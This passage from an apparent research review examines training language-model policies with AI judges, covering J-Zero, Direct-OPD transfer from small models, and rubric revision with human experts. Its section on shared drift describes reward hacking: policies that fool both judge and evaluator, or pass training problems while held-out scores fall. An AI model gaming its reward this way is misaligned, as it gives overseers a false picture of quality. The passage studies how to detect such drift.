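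J-Zero's lead over earlier methods is less impressive than it looks because its Skywork judge had already been trained on a large set of outside preferences, which R-Zero and G-Zero didn't use. The "Zero" in J-Zero's name refers to starting from zero data. On open-ended tests, J-Zero with the 8B judge scored 8.2 points higher than R-Zero, and it led by 3.7 points when the judge was kept fixed.

Chu and colleagues conclude that the policy stopped improving because it had reached the fixed judge's limit. But the 3B judge should have a lower limit than the main 8B judge, and the policy trained with it still scored 3.2 points higher on open-ended tests when both judges stayed fixed. The experiment also doesn't clearly test a judge weaker than its policy, since the 4B policy was an untuned base model and the 8B judge was specialized.

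The gains may also depend on that starting point. About two thirds of the open-ended gain came from AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, where the score rose from 6.2 to 28.6. Part of this rise may come from a base model learning to answer like an assistant. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained to do that, improved by only 0.35 points on the open-ended tests.

### Whether the evaluators would notice shared drift

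Retraining creates a new risk that the judge and policy will drift together toward responses that score well but aren't better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that this can happen if nothing outside the loop corrects them. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026), the judge and policy shared one small set of added parameters. The model passed more of its training problems, but its score on a separate programming test fell.

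J-Zero's evaluation would probably have revealed a collapse like that, because the models that graded its open-ended tests, Qwen3.6-27B and gemma-4-31B, supplied no training labels. Scores on mathematics and other checkable tasks also kept rising, which would be unlikely if the policy had learned only to get higher scores from its judge. The retrained judge also improved from 92.6% to 94.0% on RM-Bench, which tests reward models on fixed pairs of responses. Most of that improvement was on pairs where the worse response had the more elaborate style, which is evidence against a growing preference for polish.

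Answers assembled from several parts probably cover more ground than direct ones, so the judge may learn to reward broad coverage even where a short answer would be better. This drift could have gone unnoticed if the evaluators also favor broad coverage, because their scores would rise too. AlpacaEval corrects for length, but not for every bias of this kind. No people graded the answers, and Claude, which checked the labels, could have the same bias.

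The runs were also short. Each iteration trained the policy for 15 steps, so ten iterations total only 150 steps. Liu and colleagues' policies took several hundred steps to find outputs that fooled both judge and evaluator. A longer run, with people reading samples from each stage, would be a much better test.

Using two unrelated models may reduce the risk. In *Co-RL* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model supplied each other's rewards on mathematics. Training stayed stable, and both finished about 22 percentage points higher on MATH-500 than when each learned from its own majority answers. Two models can still make the same errors, and a mathematics test can't show whether they would develop the same poor preferences about writing.

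### Training a small model first

Many judges are stronger than a lab's small models, even when none is stronger than its best model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a small model with reinforcement learning and then transfer the resulting change to a larger one.

Copying the small model's answers would also copy its limitations. Their method, Direct-OPD, instead compares the small model's probabilities before and after training. For each token that the larger model considers, the reward is:

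token reward = log(small model's probability after training ÷ its probability before training)

The reward is positive for tokens that training made more likely. In the earlier formula for the ideal policy under a drift penalty, the log of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one equals the response's score divided by the strength of the penalty, minus a constant for each prompt. So in theory, the reward that trained the small model can be recovered by comparing the model before and after training.

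Suppose, using invented numbers, that training raised the small model's probability of starting with a diagram from 10% to 20%, and that the larger model starts with one 30% of the time. The ratio of new to old probability is 2 for a diagram and 80 ÷ 90, or 0.89, for everything else. With a penalty strength of 1, the larger model's ideal new probability is 0.30 × 2 ÷ (0.30 × 2 + 0.70 × 0.89), or about 49%. The larger model's probability rises as the small model's did, but from its own starting point of 30%.

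The experiments used competition mathematics, and the small model's original reward came from an answer checker. The scores below are average accuracy on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model (1.5B), reinforcement learning | 28.5 → 51.3 | 24.0 → 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Direct-OPD | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B, Direct-OPD | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
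| Qwen3-4B, Direct-OPD | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |

The 7B and 4B models improved even though they were already better than the trained small model. Ordinary distillation, which imitates the small model's final probabilities, lowered the 7B model's AIME 2024 score from 56.7 to about 50.

The method also saves compute. In a separate comparison, training a 1.5B model for 1,500 steps took about 5,120 GPU-hours, and the transfer took another 32. Training the 7B model directly for the same number of steps took about 10,240 GPU-hours. The transferred model was more accurate than the directly trained one.

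But the transferred reward is reliable only on text that the small models handle well. Training on the first 2,000 tokens of each response worked better than training on the first 6,000, probably because the small models' probabilities become less meaningful late in a long solution. The best penalty for drifting differed between pairs of models, and a higher reward didn't always mean better accuracy, so a developer without an answer key would have trouble choosing these settings.

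For open-ended tasks, a lab could use its best judge to train a small model that is clearly weaker than the judge, then transfer the changes from that training to the model that no judge can grade well. Feng and colleagues didn't test this. If the small model learned to exploit the judge, the transfer would probably carry that over too.

### New information and better use of the same judgment

None of these three approaches reliably corrects an error that the judge makes every time. Suppose a judge always accepts confident medical advice that is out of date. Averaging eight votes, as Kenton and colleagues do, reduces random errors but not this one. Direct-OPD would pass the error on to the larger model. A large reward model trained on the judge's labels might ignore scattered mistakes, but it can easily learn a consistent one as part of the task. All three make better use of the judge's existing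 judgments, so they work best when its errors are mostly random.

A critic adds information if it draws on the current advice and the judge can check the claim. J-Zero's divided answers add information if working through the parts reveals something the direct answer missed. In both cases, the information comes from extra work by the policy's own model. This work can correct errors that the judge misses, but an error that the policy's model also makes will probably remain.

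Correcting shared errors requires information from outside the training loop, such as an experiment, a reference answer or a person. Rubric-guided training without a judge also depends on outside information when people or a stronger model write the rubric. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes VeriFine, a system that requests human help only where it is most needed. When the policy stops improving, an AI agent revises the judge's rubric and asks experts to settle disagreements. On reasoning about driving, the correlation between the judge's scores and people's ratings was 0.55 before these revisions and 0.85 after them. With the same amount of training, the policy improved from 68.1 to 83.1. The method still needs experts who can tell which answer is right, and there may be none for tasks beyond human ability.
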